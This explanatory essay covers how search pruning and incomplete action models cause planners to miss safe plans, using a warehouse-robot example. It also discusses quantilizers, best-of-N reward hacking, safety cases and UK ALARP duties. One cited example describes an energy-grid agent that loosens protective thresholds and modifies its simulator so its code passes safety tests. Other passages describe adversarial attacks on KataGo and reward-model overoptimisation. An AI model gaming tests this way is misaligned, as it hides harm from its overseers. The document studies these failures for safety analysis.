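More search made KataGo harder to beat but didn't remove the weakness. The defences worked against attacks the programs had already faced. During the nine rounds, each new version quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games against the previous adversary. A tester who used only that adversary would have estimated a loss rate below 5%. But a new adversary won 81% of its games against the final version, after training with less than 5% of the computing power used to train that version.

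### No misses in 300 tasks

Suppose a planner finds a safe plan in all of 300 test tasks. If its true miss rate is p and the tasks are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. For p = 1%, the chance is 4.9%. A tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 1%. In general, the limit after n tasks without a miss is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

so a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000 tasks and a limit of 0.01% about 30,000. One miss in 300 tasks raises the limit to 1.6%, and three misses raise it to 2.6%. Unlike the theoretical bounds for sampling-based planners, this calculation requires no knowledge of how the planner works.

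It does require independent tasks from the distribution the planner will face. States from Steinmetz and colleagues' random walks aren't independent, because many walks start from states that earlier walks produced. A planner that fails in one state may also fail in neighbouring states, so 300 such states can contain much less information than 300 independent tasks.

The Scanalyzer results show how much the miss rate depends on the distribution of test states. If the 50 competition tasks had been a random sample, solving all of them would have put the miss rate below 5.8%. The uniform walks gave 4.0%, within this limit, but the biased walks gave 28.5% with the same network. Both figures are correct for the states on which they were measured. An opponent who looks for weaknesses, as in Go, changes the distribution even more.

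### Rare emergencies

As with learned action models, a planner can have a low overall miss rate and still fail in every emergency, and a random sample of test tasks may include no emergencies. If one warehouse task in 2,000 is an emergency, a random sample of 300 tasks has an 86% chance of including none, so a planner that misses the safe plan in every emergency would probably still pass the test.

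A random sample would need about 6,000 tasks to have a 95% chance of including even one emergency. Testing 300 emergencies separately is more efficient and gives them their own limit. That limit applies only to the kinds of emergency in the sample, so a planner that handles 300 blocked aisles may still fail in a fire.

### Larger tasks

Tests often leave out large tasks because nobody knows whether they have a safe plan. Suppose a complete planner finds safe plans for 600 out of 1,000 tasks and runs out of time on the other 400. The planner under test finds safe plans for 594 of the 600, a miss rate of 1%. It also solves 150 of the other 400, leaving 250 that neither planner can solve. The miss rate over all solvable tasks could then be anywhere from 0.8% (6 out of 750), if none of those 250 has a safe plan, to 25.6% (256 out of 1,000), if they all do.

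Results on small tasks are a poor guide to the 250 unsolved ones because planners usually do worse as tasks grow. LeanPlan, for example, did worse on tasks with more objects than its training tasks. Testers could include larger tasks by planting solutions in them, but these may be easier or harder for a planner than the large tasks it is used on.

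## What follows if the missed plans are the safe ones?

Tests can show how often a planner misses a safe plan, but the harm from a miss depends on how the planning task treats risk. The task may leave risk out, set a limit on it, or convert it into minutes. In the warehouse, losing R3, the route behind the missing door, has a different effect in each case.

### Time is the only objective

A planner that only minimises time returns R1, whether or not the door is on its list. It can certify that no route takes less than 10 minutes, which is true of the actual building as well as the model.

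The certificate gives no information about collisions. Over 1,000 trips, R1 would lead to about 40 collisions and R3 to about one. The extra collisions come from the objective, not the omission. The omission matters only to someone who compares the alternatives before accepting R1.

### Risk has a hard limit

With a limit of 0.5%, the planner wrongly reports that no acceptable route exists, and the robot stays where it is. If the parcel can wait, the result is a delay. If the parcel contains medicine that a patient needs within the hour, staying put is dangerous too, and the robot misses the only acceptable option because of the false report.

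The harm also depends on what people do after the report. The manager might raise the limit to 1.5%. The planner would then return R2 with a valid proof that no faster route meets the new limit, but R2 has ten times the risk of R3. Or a worker might deliver the parcel by forklift while the robot stays put, at a collision risk of, say, 2%, which is 20 times that of R3.

### Risk has a price

The planner can also include collision risk in each route's score. The table shows these scores, in minutes, at three penalties per collision. With a penalty of 1,000 minutes, for example, R2 scores 12 + 1% × 1,000 = 22.

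| Route | Time | Risk | Score at 100 minutes | Score at 1,000 minutes | Score at 10,000 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 10 | 4% | 14 | 50 | 410 |
| R2 | 12 | 1% | 13 | 22 | 112 |
| R3 | 14 | 0.1% | 14.1 | 15 | 24 |

R3 has the lowest score only if the penalty for a collision is more than about 222 minutes. Below that, missing R3 doesn't change the planner's choice. With a penalty of 1,000 minutes, missing R3 raises the best available score from 15 to 22.

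With risk weighted this way, a bounded-suboptimal planner with w = 1.5 may return any route that scores up to 1.5 × 15 = 22.5, so it may return R2 even if the door is on its list. The planner would have searched the full solution space and met its guarantee, yet the robot would take ten times the necessary risk.

To see how much risk such a guarantee allows, let T and ρ be the time and risk of the returned route, T* and ρ* those of the best route, and λ the price of a collision. The guarantee is T + λρ ≤ w(T* + λρ*), which rearranges to

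ρ ≤ wρ* + (wT* − T)/λ

A bound on risk alone would have only the first term. The second term is the extra risk that a faster route may carry. For a 10-minute route at 1,000 minutes per collision, the limit is 0.15% + 1.1% = 1.25%, or 12.5 times the risk of R3. At 10,000 minutes per collision, the limit falls to 0.26%.

A higher collision penalty tightens the bound on risk, but it also makes the planner accept long detours. At a penalty of 10,000 minutes per collision, the planner would accept a detour of up to 90 minutes to cut the risk from 1% to 0.1%. Checking the returned plan against a separate risk limit avoids this trade-off but may leave the planner with no acceptable plan.

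### Listing all plans up to a cost

A planner can also return several plans and let a person or another program compare their risks. *Top-quality planning* is the task of finding every plan with a cost of at most q. *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (2024) expresses this limit as b times the lowest cost. In the warehouse, with time as the cost, b = 1.2 gives R1 and R2, and including R3 requires b to be at least 1.4. A user who doesn't know about R3 can't know that 1.4 is enough.

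The lists can be very long. If a robot has ten independent jobs, it can do them in 3,628,800 different orders, each of which is a separate plan. Katz, Lee and Sohrabi (2024), in *Unifying and Certifying Top-Quality Planning*, describe three ways to shorten the list, and each of them can remove a safe plan:

- *Unordered* planning keeps one plan for each collection of actions, whatever their order. But switching on a warning light before entering an aisle is safer than switching it on afterwards.
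- *Subset* planning may leave out a plan if the list has another that uses only some of the same actions. A plan in which the robot sounds its horn at a blind corner can disappear, because the horn isn't necessary for reaching the goal.
- *Loopless* planning leaves out plans that return to an earlier state. If the model doesn't record where the forklifts are, waiting for one to pass changes no facts, so it counts as a loop.

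*Some Orders Are Important* preserves some orders and ignores others, but somebody still has to identify which orders affect safety.

Top-quality planning needs either a search that loses no plan costing at most q or a proof that it lost none. In the method Katz and colleagues describe for obtaining the proof, a checker first confirms that every listed plan costs at most q. A program then changes the task so that the listed plans no longer count as solutions, and a certificate of the kind Mugdan and colleagues developed shows that no remaining plan costs q or less. An incomplete planner can therefore propose the list. The proof fails if a beam has discarded R2, but it succeeds without R3 if the action list lacks the door.

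In a related problem, *top-k planning*, the planner must find the k plans that rank best under its objective. *Symbolic Search for Optimal Planning with Expressive Extensions* (2022) recommends it when the model is incomplete or the planner hasn't been given all the user's preferences. If the door were on the list but the model had no risk figures, a planner with k = 3 would return all three routes, and a worker who knows which aisles are busy could choose R3. If 50 routes were faster than R3, however, k would have to be at least 51 to include it.

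### Listing different kinds of plan

*Diverse planning* is the task of finding k plans that differ in ways the user cares about. *Behaviour Planning* (2024) defines the task with a cost limit and a *diversity model*, a set of features chosen by the person modelling the task. *From Stories to Cities to Games* (2026) describes the method, in which the planner finds a plan, forbids all plans with the same behaviour, and repeats until it has k plans.

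If the feature is the first place the robot enters after the dock, R1, R2 and R3 are different behaviours, and the planner finds all three in three rounds, provided the door is on the list. If the feature is the number of parcels the robot carries, the three routes are the same behaviour, so the planner returns R1 and forbids the other two.

*Multiple Plans are Better than One* (2020) describes diversity as a way to provide good solutions for objectives the planner doesn't know. This works for safety if the features happen to separate safe plans from dangerous ones. Even then, the planner returns only one plan for each behaviour, so it may miss a safer plan with the same behaviour. It may also miss whole behaviours if it stops at k plans. The planner can show that no further behaviour exists only if its search in the last round is complete.

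### Listing the trade-offs between time and risk

A plan *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The *Pareto set* contains the plans that no other plan dominates. R1, R2 and R3 are all in the Pareto set for time and risk, because each reduction in risk adds two minutes.

*Small Approximate Pareto Sets for Bi-objective Shortest Paths and Other Problems* (2008) defines a shorter list, the ε-Pareto set. For every possible plan, it contains one that is at most 1 + ε times as bad on each objective. With ε = 0.5, R3 must be on the list, because no other route has a risk of 0.15% or less. R3 is also enough on its own, since its 14 minutes are within 1.5 times R1's 10 minutes. R2 alone doesn't meet this guarantee, although it was allowed when the factor of 1.5 applied to the combined score.

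This guarantee is much harder to provide, because the search has to keep every path that no other path to the same state dominates. *Approximate bi-criteria search by efficient representation of subsets of the Pareto-optimal frontier* (2020), which mentions transporting hazardous materials as an application, notes that the number of these paths can grow exponentially with the size of the graph. The planner can keep a smaller, approximate set instead, but it may discard a path only if another is provably close to it in both time and risk.

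Solving the task repeatedly with different weights on risk is easier, but it can miss plans between the extremes. If R2 had a risk of 2.5%, no other route would dominate it, yet at every weight either R1 or R3 would have a lower score. An optimal search with a high enough weight on risk always finds the lowest-risk route, provided that route is in the searched space. The intermediate routes matter when the lowest-risk one is too slow.

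*A multi-vehicle covering tour problem with speed optimization* (2019) instead sets a limit on total risk, solves the task, and then raises the limit by a fixed step. This can't guarantee finding the whole curve. In the warehouse, a step of 4 percentage points would go from R3 to R1 and miss R2.

### Always listing the options to stop or ask

A designer can exempt a few options from all pruning, such as waiting or asking an operator. This adds no search, but the planner needs realistic scores for these options. Suppose that if the robot waits, a person will deliver the parcel by hand after 60 minutes, with no collision risk. If a collision counts as 1,000 minutes, waiting scores 60, which is worse than any of the routes. If it counts as 10,000 minutes, waiting is better than R2, which scores 112, so a planner that lacks R3 would wait.

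Asking can also bring in plans from outside the model. Suppose that an answer takes 5 minutes and the operator knows about R3 with probability p. If the operator doesn't, the robot takes R2. At 1,000 minutes per collision, the expected score is

5 + 15p + 22(1 − p) = 27 − 7p

This is below 22 if p is more than 71%. At 10,000 minutes per collision, asking is worthwhile if p is more than about 6%. The planner can't calculate p from its own search, so the designers would need records of how often operators have known a better route.

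Waiting also has to be safe, which is the same condition that a monitor's fallback must meet.

### When an omission protects

So far, the missing plan has been a safe one, but a planner can also miss a harmful plan. If a planner always returns the best plan in the space it searches, leaving out one plan changes the result only if the planner would otherwise have returned that plan. The table shows what happens in the warehouse if one route is missing.

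| Missing route | Result when minimising time | Result when minimising risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | R1, 4% risk | R3, 0.1% risk |
| R1 | R2, 1% risk | R3, 0.1% risk |
| R2 | R1, 4% risk | R3, 0.1% risk |
| R3 | R1, 4% risk | R2, 1% risk |

Although missing a plan can only raise the risk when the planner minimises risk, it can only lower the risk when the planner minimises time, because the fastest route is also the most dangerous. Missing plans therefore makes the planner safer only if the best-scoring plan is harmful, which is more likely when the objective leaves out something important.

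*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes the general case for restricting a very capable planner. In one of its examples, an AI agent maintains an energy grid's software and tries to reduce the number of outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them and modifies the simulator so that its code still passes the safety tests. An agent that did nothing would leave the grid as safe as before, and one that acted at random would probably fail to get any change accepted.

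They prove that under certain conditions an agent that fully optimises an imperfect objective falls below a safety threshold on average, unless the objective contains a very large amount of information about what people want. If V is the threshold, on a scale where 1 is the best possible value, the objective must contain at least

( V · log₂(V/v) + (1 − V) · log₂((1 − V)/(1 − v)) ) / p

bits. Here v is roughly the value of pursuing an unrelated goal, and p is the highest chance that any particular outcome is attainable. With V = 0.5, v = 0.01 and p = one in a million, this is about 2.3 million bits. The number is so large because the objective has to identify enough safe outcomes for at least one of them to be attainable. Marklund and colleagues expect the real figure to be prohibitive, since describing even one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes.

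The theorem assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of others. A second version allows outcomes to share a value within groups, but not between them. The theorem also assumes that the designers fix the objective in advance. Neither assumption fits the warehouse well, because nearby routes tend to have similar risks and the manager can change the objective after a near miss. The argument applies better to agents that can change their surroundings in ways their designers didn't foresee.

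Marklund and colleagues also prove that limited optimisation can do better than both full optimisation and acting without information. The theorem shows that a suitable objective and limit exist, but it doesn't provide a way to find them.

### The quantilizer bound

A *quantilizer* limits optimisation with a numerical guarantee. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed it in a paper that MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. The quantilizer starts from a *base distribution* D of plans that people already trust, such as the routes that human drivers take. It ranks the plans by score, keeps the best ones that together hold a fraction q of D's probability, and picks one at random in proportion to its probability under D.

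Let c(a) ≥ 0 be the harm that plan a does but the score leaves out, and let Q(a) be the probability that the quantilizer picks a. This probability is D(a)/q for the plans it keeps, possibly less for the one at the cut-off, and zero for the rest. So Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every plan, and

average harm of the quantilizer = Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ Σ D(a)·c(a) / q = average harm of the base distribution / q

With q = 0.1, the quantilizer does on average at most ten times as much unmeasured harm as the drivers, and this bound holds even if nobody knows which plans are harmful.

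For example, suppose the fastest route cuts through an area where staff take their breaks, and the score doesn't account for this. Suppose also that drivers take this route on one trip in 1,000. A planner that always picks the fastest route goes through the break area on every trip. A quantilizer does so on 1% of trips with q = 0.1 and on 10% with q = 0.01.

Taylor also proved that no method gets a better average score under the same limit on harm. If no plan may be more than 1/q times as likely as it is in D, the best average score comes from raising the probabilities of the top-scoring plans to that limit, starting with the best, until they add up to 1, as a quantilizer does.

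The quantilizer's guarantee comes from choosing at random among trusted plans, so an ordinary planner that misses some plans doesn't have it. A beam search might discard 99% of the routes and still keep the one through the break area. The planner would then take that route every time, which is 1,000 times as often as the drivers do.

### Evidence from best-of-N sampling

*Best-of-N sampling* is closer to a quantilizer. A language model writes N answers, a reward model scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. The system can return an answer only if the model wrote it, so the probability of returning a given answer is at most N times the probability that the model writes it in a single try. By the same calculation as for the quantilizer, the average unmeasured harm is at most N times that of a single answer. With N = 512, this bound allows a lot of harm. If the planner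 in the example sampled 512 of the drivers' routes and took the fastest, it would go through the break area about 40% of the time.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) measured how accuracy changes as N increases. It tested a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on two sets of mathematics problems and one set of other reasoning tasks. The last two columns show results for a version that subtracts a penalty for unusual answers from the score.

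| Benchmark | Best accuracy at any N | Accuracy at N = 512 | Best accuracy, with penalty | Accuracy at N = 512, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% | 82.6% | 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% | 12.3% | 10.1% |
| BBH-Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% | 18.5% | 11.0% |

With more samples, the highest-scoring answer is more likely to be an unusual one, and the reward model scores unusual answers less reliably. Yu and colleagues trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. Its error is larger on unusual answers, so they used that error as a penalty. With the penalty, the system could consider all 512 answers and still lose less accuracy, so restricting the search isn't the only remedy. They trained the second network only on GSM8K problems. On the other two benchmarks, ranking answers by the penalty alone worked better than combining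 it with the reward model's score, which suggests that the score was of little use there.

How much selection a reward model can support depends on its training data, as Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, show. They assume that the true quality of answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and that the reward model learns from M comparisons between pairs of answers. They prove that the average gain in true quality is at most

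σ · √( 2 · min{ K, ln(1 + 2sM) } )

where s is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question, and K measures how far the selection departs from the model's usual answers. For best-of-N, the standard value of K is ln N − (N − 1)/N. If s is 0.001, the bound stops rising at an N of about 18 with 3,000 comparisons, and at about 1,600 with 300,000. More selection than this can't raise the bound and may do harm.

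In the experiments, a large reward model stood in for human judgement, and smaller ones were trained on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. The highest true quality that best-of-N reached, with N up to 8,192, rose roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, as the theory predicts. Because this growth is so slow, collecting more data does little to make heavy optimisation worthwhile.

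Stronger selection doesn't always lower true quality. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that if a reward model overrates every answer by the same amount, the ranking is still correct and more selection does no harm. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes four possible patterns as selection gets stronger: true quality may keep rising, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. Limiting the search helps if quality rises and then falls, or falls from the start. If quality falls and then rises, a limit in the wrong place could stop the search where quality is lowest.

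*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) judges answers by how often they win a comparison instead of by their average quality, and presents a variant of best-of-N that provably removes the decline on this measure. These experiments support the claim that more search can make results worse. None of them measured physical danger, so they don't support the claim that the routes a planner misses are usually the dangerous ones.

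### Objections to relying on omissions

Limiting optimisation also removes good plans. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) objects that such limits restrict an agent's planning everywhere and considerably reduce its performance, and doesn't expect the added safety to justify the loss. The report is more positive about training agents without rewards for long-term outcomes. This can prevent strategies that exploit the reward over many steps, while leaving the agent's short-term planning intact.

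The quantilizer bound depends on the base distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the idea with a large heap of apples in which only one is rotten, so an apple picked at random is very probably fine. It then asks where trusted distributions come from. In the warehouse, the drivers' routes are a reasonable choice. But if no driver has ever used R3, its probability in D is zero, so a quantilizer never picks it, whatever the value of q. This protects against unfamiliar dangerous plans, but it also excludes unfamiliar safe ones.

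The bound also assumes that the score leaves out only harm. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) extends it to plans with unmeasured benefits. If these benefits are at most B per plan, the limit on average unmeasured harm rises by (1/q − 1) · B. Suppose 90% of the drivers' trips have an unmeasured benefit of 1, because the driver closes a fire door on the way. On the fastest 10% of trips, the driver skips this and does unmeasured harm of 9. The drivers do no net harm on average, but a quantilizer with q = 0.1 discards all the safe trips and does harm of 9 every time.

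If unmeasured benefits and harms are both unlimited, only imitating the base distribution has a guarantee. If harm is limited but benefits aren't, either imitation or full optimisation has a better guarantee than a quantilizer. *When to use quantilization* argues that the unlimited case is the realistic one for an AI that carries out fully general tasks on its own, because its actions can have far-reaching effects.

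Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks with a misleading score. In one, a pinball program could earn points by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer didn't want. Quantilizers did better than full optimisation in all three tasks, but they clearly beat imitation only in a task with a hopping robot, and only with q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including pinball, the only task to which the guarantee applied. Imitation can therefore be the better choice even where the theory favours quantilizers.

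Repeated decisions weaken the bound further. If a quantilizer with q = 0.5 chooses each of ten steps separately, it can make each step twice as likely as in the base distribution, and a particular sequence 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely. Choosing among whole plans avoids this, but requires a base distribution over them. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to decisions over many steps, under an assumption about how the costs of different steps are related, and gives a polynomial-time algorithm.

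### Finding out which plans a planner loses

A developer can run a planner twice on the same tasks, once with its usual pruning and once with a complete search, and compare the harm done by the two plans. Suppose that in 500 tasks the two plans are equally safe in 430, the complete search returns the safer one in 50, and the pruned search returns the safer one in 20. If pruning were equally likely to make a plan safer or less safe, a split at least this uneven would occur less than once in 1,000 times. The developer could conclude that, on tasks like these, pruning makes this planner's plans less safe more often than it makes them safer.

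The comparison needs a measure of harm that the planner doesn't use. If both searches minimise the same risk figure, the complete search can never do worse by that figure, even if it picks a route through the break area. Records of actual collisions, a more detailed simulator or the judgement of experienced drivers could serve as the independent measure. Yu and colleagues similarly checked answers against known solutions instead of the reward model's scores.

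If a task is too large for a complete search, the developer can increase the beam width or the time limit in stages and measure the harm at each stage. If the harm falls, the smaller searches were missing safe plans, and if it rises, they were missing harmful ones. Results from small searches may not hold for much larger ones, because *Embedded Agency* notes that some ways of exploiting a flawed objective appear only when the optimisation is very strong.

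A pruning rule might remove many slightly risky routes on ordinary days but also remove the only way out during a fire. The developer therefore has to test emergencies separately, as with miss rates, and weigh each difference by the amount of harm.

Neither search can return R3 while the door is missing from their shared action list. Drivers who use an unlisted door reveal the missing option, and their accident records help show whether it is safe.

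## What can these guarantees support in a safety case?

Before a warehouse lets a robot drive among its staff, somebody usually has to convince a manager, an insurer or a regulator that the robot is safe enough. In many high-risk industries, the operator does this with a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces safety cases to the UK nuclear industry, which formally introduced them in 1965. Operators start a safety case when development begins and maintain it until they decommission the system.

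### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

A safety case starts with a broad claim and divides it into narrower ones until evidence can support each of them. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Engineers often draw this structure as a diagram, for example in Goal Structuring Notation. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also lists the scope, the conditions in which the case holds, as a component. For a robot, the scope might specify the floors it may use and the hours when it may drive.

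A *defeater* is a reason to doubt that a claim is true or that the evidence supports it. Suppose the warehouse claims that no route has a collision risk below 1%, and supports this with a certificate computed from the action list without the door. Any of these facts would be a defeater:

- A worker regularly takes R3, which has a risk of 0.1%. This contradicts the claim.
- The action list comes from a floor plan that predates the last renovation. A safer route may or may not exist, but the certificate no longer supports a claim about the building.
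- The program that checked the certificate has a bug. The evidence itself is then unreliable.

The warehouse operator can respond with new evidence, a change to the robot or a narrower claim. The narrower claim that no route made of the *listed* actions has a risk below 1% would still hold after the door was discovered. But it would be less useful to a regulator, who has to judge the actual building.

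### A safety case for the warehouse robot

Suppose that the manager has set the risk limit at 1.5% per trip and the robot takes R2, which has a risk of 1%. The broad claim is that the robot is acceptably safe for delivering parcels from the dock to the packing station. Three narrower claims support it:

| Claim | Guarantee that could support it | Other evidence needed | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
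| **Plan claim:** every plan the robot carries out meets the risk limit | A validator checks each plan | Collision records behind the risk figures | An aisle is busier than it was when the records were made |
| **Fallback claim:** the robot stays safe if planning fails | The proof that the monitor always has a checked fallback | Measured stopping distances and checking times | Forklifts drive faster than the model allows |
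| **Options claim:** the robot passes over no safer option that is reasonably practicable | A lower-bound certificate on risk, for the listed actions | A record of how people looked for unlisted options | A usable door is missing from the list |

Comparing two warehouses that differ only in the door at the start of R3 shows which claims depend on what the search left out. The door opens in one warehouse, where only this robot could use it, and is bricked up in the other. The robot takes R2 in both, with the same risk and fallbacks, so the plan and fallback claims are equally true in both. If there are no other options, the options claim is true where the door is bricked up and probably false where it opens. The planner's output is identical in both warehouses, so it can't be used to tell which one the robot is in.

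The plan claim and the fallback claim still depend on the model. A hazard missing from the model, such as forklifts coming through the door, can defeat all three claims, while missing a safe plan can defeat only the options claim.

A suboptimality bound, a low miss rate in tests and probabilistic completeness only partly support the options claim, because none of them shows that the planner found the safest route on a particular trip.

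In the UK, a safety case can't leave out the options claim, because meeting a fixed risk limit isn't enough. Employers also have a legal duty to reduce risks further where they reasonably can.

### "So far as is reasonably practicable"

The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect their staff and other people "so far as is reasonably practicable". Regulators usually speak of reducing risks "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, which means essentially the same. The Court of Appeal defined "reasonably practicable" in 1949, in *Edwards v National Coal Board*. Under that definition, a business owner weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may leave out a safety measure only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk.

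This test favours safety more than an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits does. *ALARP "at a glance"*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), explains that a measure can be reasonably practicable even if its costs exceed its benefits. Spending £1 million to prevent five bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not be.

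No law defines how large a disproportion must be to count as gross. According to *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, guidance that the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation issued in October 2025, John Locke, a former head of the Health and Safety Executive, proposed at a public inquiry that costs could be up to three times the benefits for risks to workers. For risks to the public, he suggested a factor of about two for low risks and about ten for higher ones.

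Suppose the robot makes 10,000 trips a year and the average collision causes £500 of harm. Using R3 instead of R2 adds two minutes to each trip, which costs £1. The other two rows assume that the robot already uses R3.

| Measure | Collisions prevented per year | Value of the harm prevented | Yearly cost | Cost divided by value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use R3 instead of R2 | 90 | £45,000 | £10,000 | 0.2 |
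| Add warning lights that halve R3's risk | 5 | £2,500 | £5,000 | 2 |
| Add a fence that removes R3's risk | 10 | £5,000 | £60,000 | 12 |

With Locke's factor of three for workers, the employer would have to use R3 and install the lights, although the lights cost twice as much as the harm they prevent. The employer could leave out the fence. ONR warns that such a calculation can't settle the matter by itself, and ONR doesn't consider whether the operator can afford the measure.

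R2 meets the manager's limit of 1.5%, so it satisfies the plan claim, but the employer would still breach the duty if R3 was a known and usable route. ONR treats the duty the same way. A risk can be low enough to need little attention from inspectors even though the operator has not yet reduced it as far as the law requires.

### Does the duty require a complete search?

Under Section 40 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, an employer accused of failing in this duty has to prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable. HSE calls this a *reverse burden*, because the prosecution normally has to prove its case. Taken literally, the law seems to require proof about every option, which no planner can provide for options missing from its action list.

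In practice, the duty is narrower. The employer only has to show that the point is more likely true than not (the balance of probabilities). The Edwards judgment, quoted in *ALARP* (Bampton, 2025), also requires the owner to weigh the risk before an accident, so the information available then matters. If nobody could reasonably have known about R3, discovering it after a collision wouldn't by itself show that the employer broke the law.

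The duty also concerns foreseeable risks. The safety magazine SHP reports that Lord Hope, in *R v Chargot*, referred to risks that any reasonable person would appreciate. HSE says it is a fallacy that employers must take every measure that could reduce a risk, however theoretical.

Regulators expect a documented search proportionate to the danger. ONR reduces the test to two questions: what more could the operator do to reduce the risk, and why shouldn't it? It expects operators to record all the options they considered, including partial measures and combinations, and to justify their choice. The search has to be more thorough if the risk is high or unfamiliar, or if no good practice has been established.

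ONR also advises inspectors to look for a search that begins with the safest option. A planner that minimises time within a risk limit does not do this, because it ignores any reduction in risk below the limit. To follow ONR's approach, the warehouse would first have the planner minimise risk, and would then justify each change to a faster but riskier route.

HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, withdrawn guidance for sites that could have major chemical accidents, argued that in most cases an operator could do more to reduce risk without shutting down the plant. That is a reason to be suspicious of reports that no safer option exists. HSE had also commissioned a database of risk-reduction measures so that inspectors could look for measures missing from an operator's list. A planner's action list needs the same kind of outside check.

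For the warehouse, a certificate covers the listed routes more thoroughly than the duty seems to require, but it doesn't cover routes missing from the list. A reasonable search for those would include walking through the building, asking drivers which doors they use and comparing the action list with a current floor plan. This would take a few hours and would probably reveal R3, so a manager who relied on the certificate alone would have a weak defence. The defence would be much better if the manager had done all this and missed only a passage sealed behind old shelving, even with an incomplete planner.

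The search also has to continue after the robot goes into service. ONR expects operators to review their assessments as circumstances and technology change, so a manager who learns about R3 has to reconsider R2. The regulators' advice may change too, as HSE has been reviewing its 2001 guidelines for inspectors. The UK government has also published principles for the nuclear industry that aim to make use of the test more consistent and proportionate without changing the legal duty.

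### What industry standards require

UL 4600 is a standard for the safety cases of autonomous products, such as self-driving cars. According to UL, which publishes it, the standard doesn't require any particular technology, set an acceptable level of risk, or give pass/fail criteria for safety. A developer can therefore use an incomplete planner, but has to argue that the vehicle is safe with it.

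UL 4600 requires certain documents, such as a log of hazards, but accepts any reasonable method of finding the hazards. Each requirement comes with a list of prompts, which are topics the developer should consider. Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* quotes an explanation that the prompts are meant to keep teams from missing something important. The lists are deliberately open-ended. According to an excerpt of the 2023 edition published by ANSI, the US standards institute, design teams should add further items, and meeting all the requirements is necessary but may not be sufficient for an acceptable safety case.

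ISO 21448, a 2022 standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but a function isn't good enough for the situation. It groups driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers try to reduce the known hazards and discover the unknown ones. For example, if a planner misses the only safe path around an obstacle, the scenario is hazardous even though no component has failed. The developer might find such scenarios with the tests for missed plans, and a low miss rate would be evidence that few remain.

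ASTM F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), presents runtime monitoring as an alternative to assuring a complex aircraft function before it goes into use. The function can be commercial software that wasn't built to aerospace standards. But the monitor and the other trusted parts have to reach the level of assurance that a safety assessment sets, according to AI Standards Hub's *ASTM F 3269* (2021). The standard also addresses how to determine the safe boundaries and how much the monitor covers. It closely matches the fallback claim, but meeting it wouldn't support the options claim, because a monitor doesn't look for better plans.

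Developers rarely publish a complete safety case, and UL 4600 doesn't require them to. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* explains that an assessment report under the standard describes how far the developer has met the requirements but not what the safety case contains.

Uber's self-driving unit, Uber ATG, published the structure of its safety case in 2020. Its head of safety, Nat Beuse, told Mobility Engineering that the top-level claim was that the vehicles were sufficiently safe for public roads. Five supporting goals required the vehicles to be proficient, fail-safe, resilient, trustworthy and continuously improving. The proficiency goal, which concerns normal driving, is close to the plan claim, and the fail-safe goal is close to the fallback claim. None of the goals requires the developer to show that no safer option was available, although continuous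 improvement would require the developer to act on safer options once they are known.

### Safety cases for frontier AI

AI developers have begun to use safety cases for their most capable models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes safety cases and reviews before a model moves from research to staff use and then to public release. Two months earlier, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed making structured safety documentation a condition for continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new and complex behaviour at each level of capability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

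According to *Safety cases for frontier AI*, the developer of a system with dangerous capabilities can argue that safeguards would prevent serious harm, which resembles the fallback claim, or that the system won't use its capabilities to cause catastrophic harm. For a less capable system, the developer can make an *inability argument*, that the system lacks those capabilities.

An inability argument is a claim about every way of using the model, so it has the same form as a claim that no plan exists. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, show how to build one for cyberattacks:

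1. Identify risk models, which describe how the AI could contribute to harm. For example, a criminal with little training might use it to break into a company's network.
2. Derive proxy tasks from each risk model, such as finding a flaw in a test server.
3. Define the evaluation settings, such as the tools the AI may use and the number of attempts.
4. Connect the results to the claim. If the AI fails the proxy tasks, this is evidence that it can't carry out the attack.

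The proxy tasks have to cover every route to the harm, just as the barrier in a motion planning proof has to cut every path. If the AI can't find new flaws but can trick an employee into revealing a password, its failure on the test server doesn't show that the company is safe.

### A failed search for a dangerous ability

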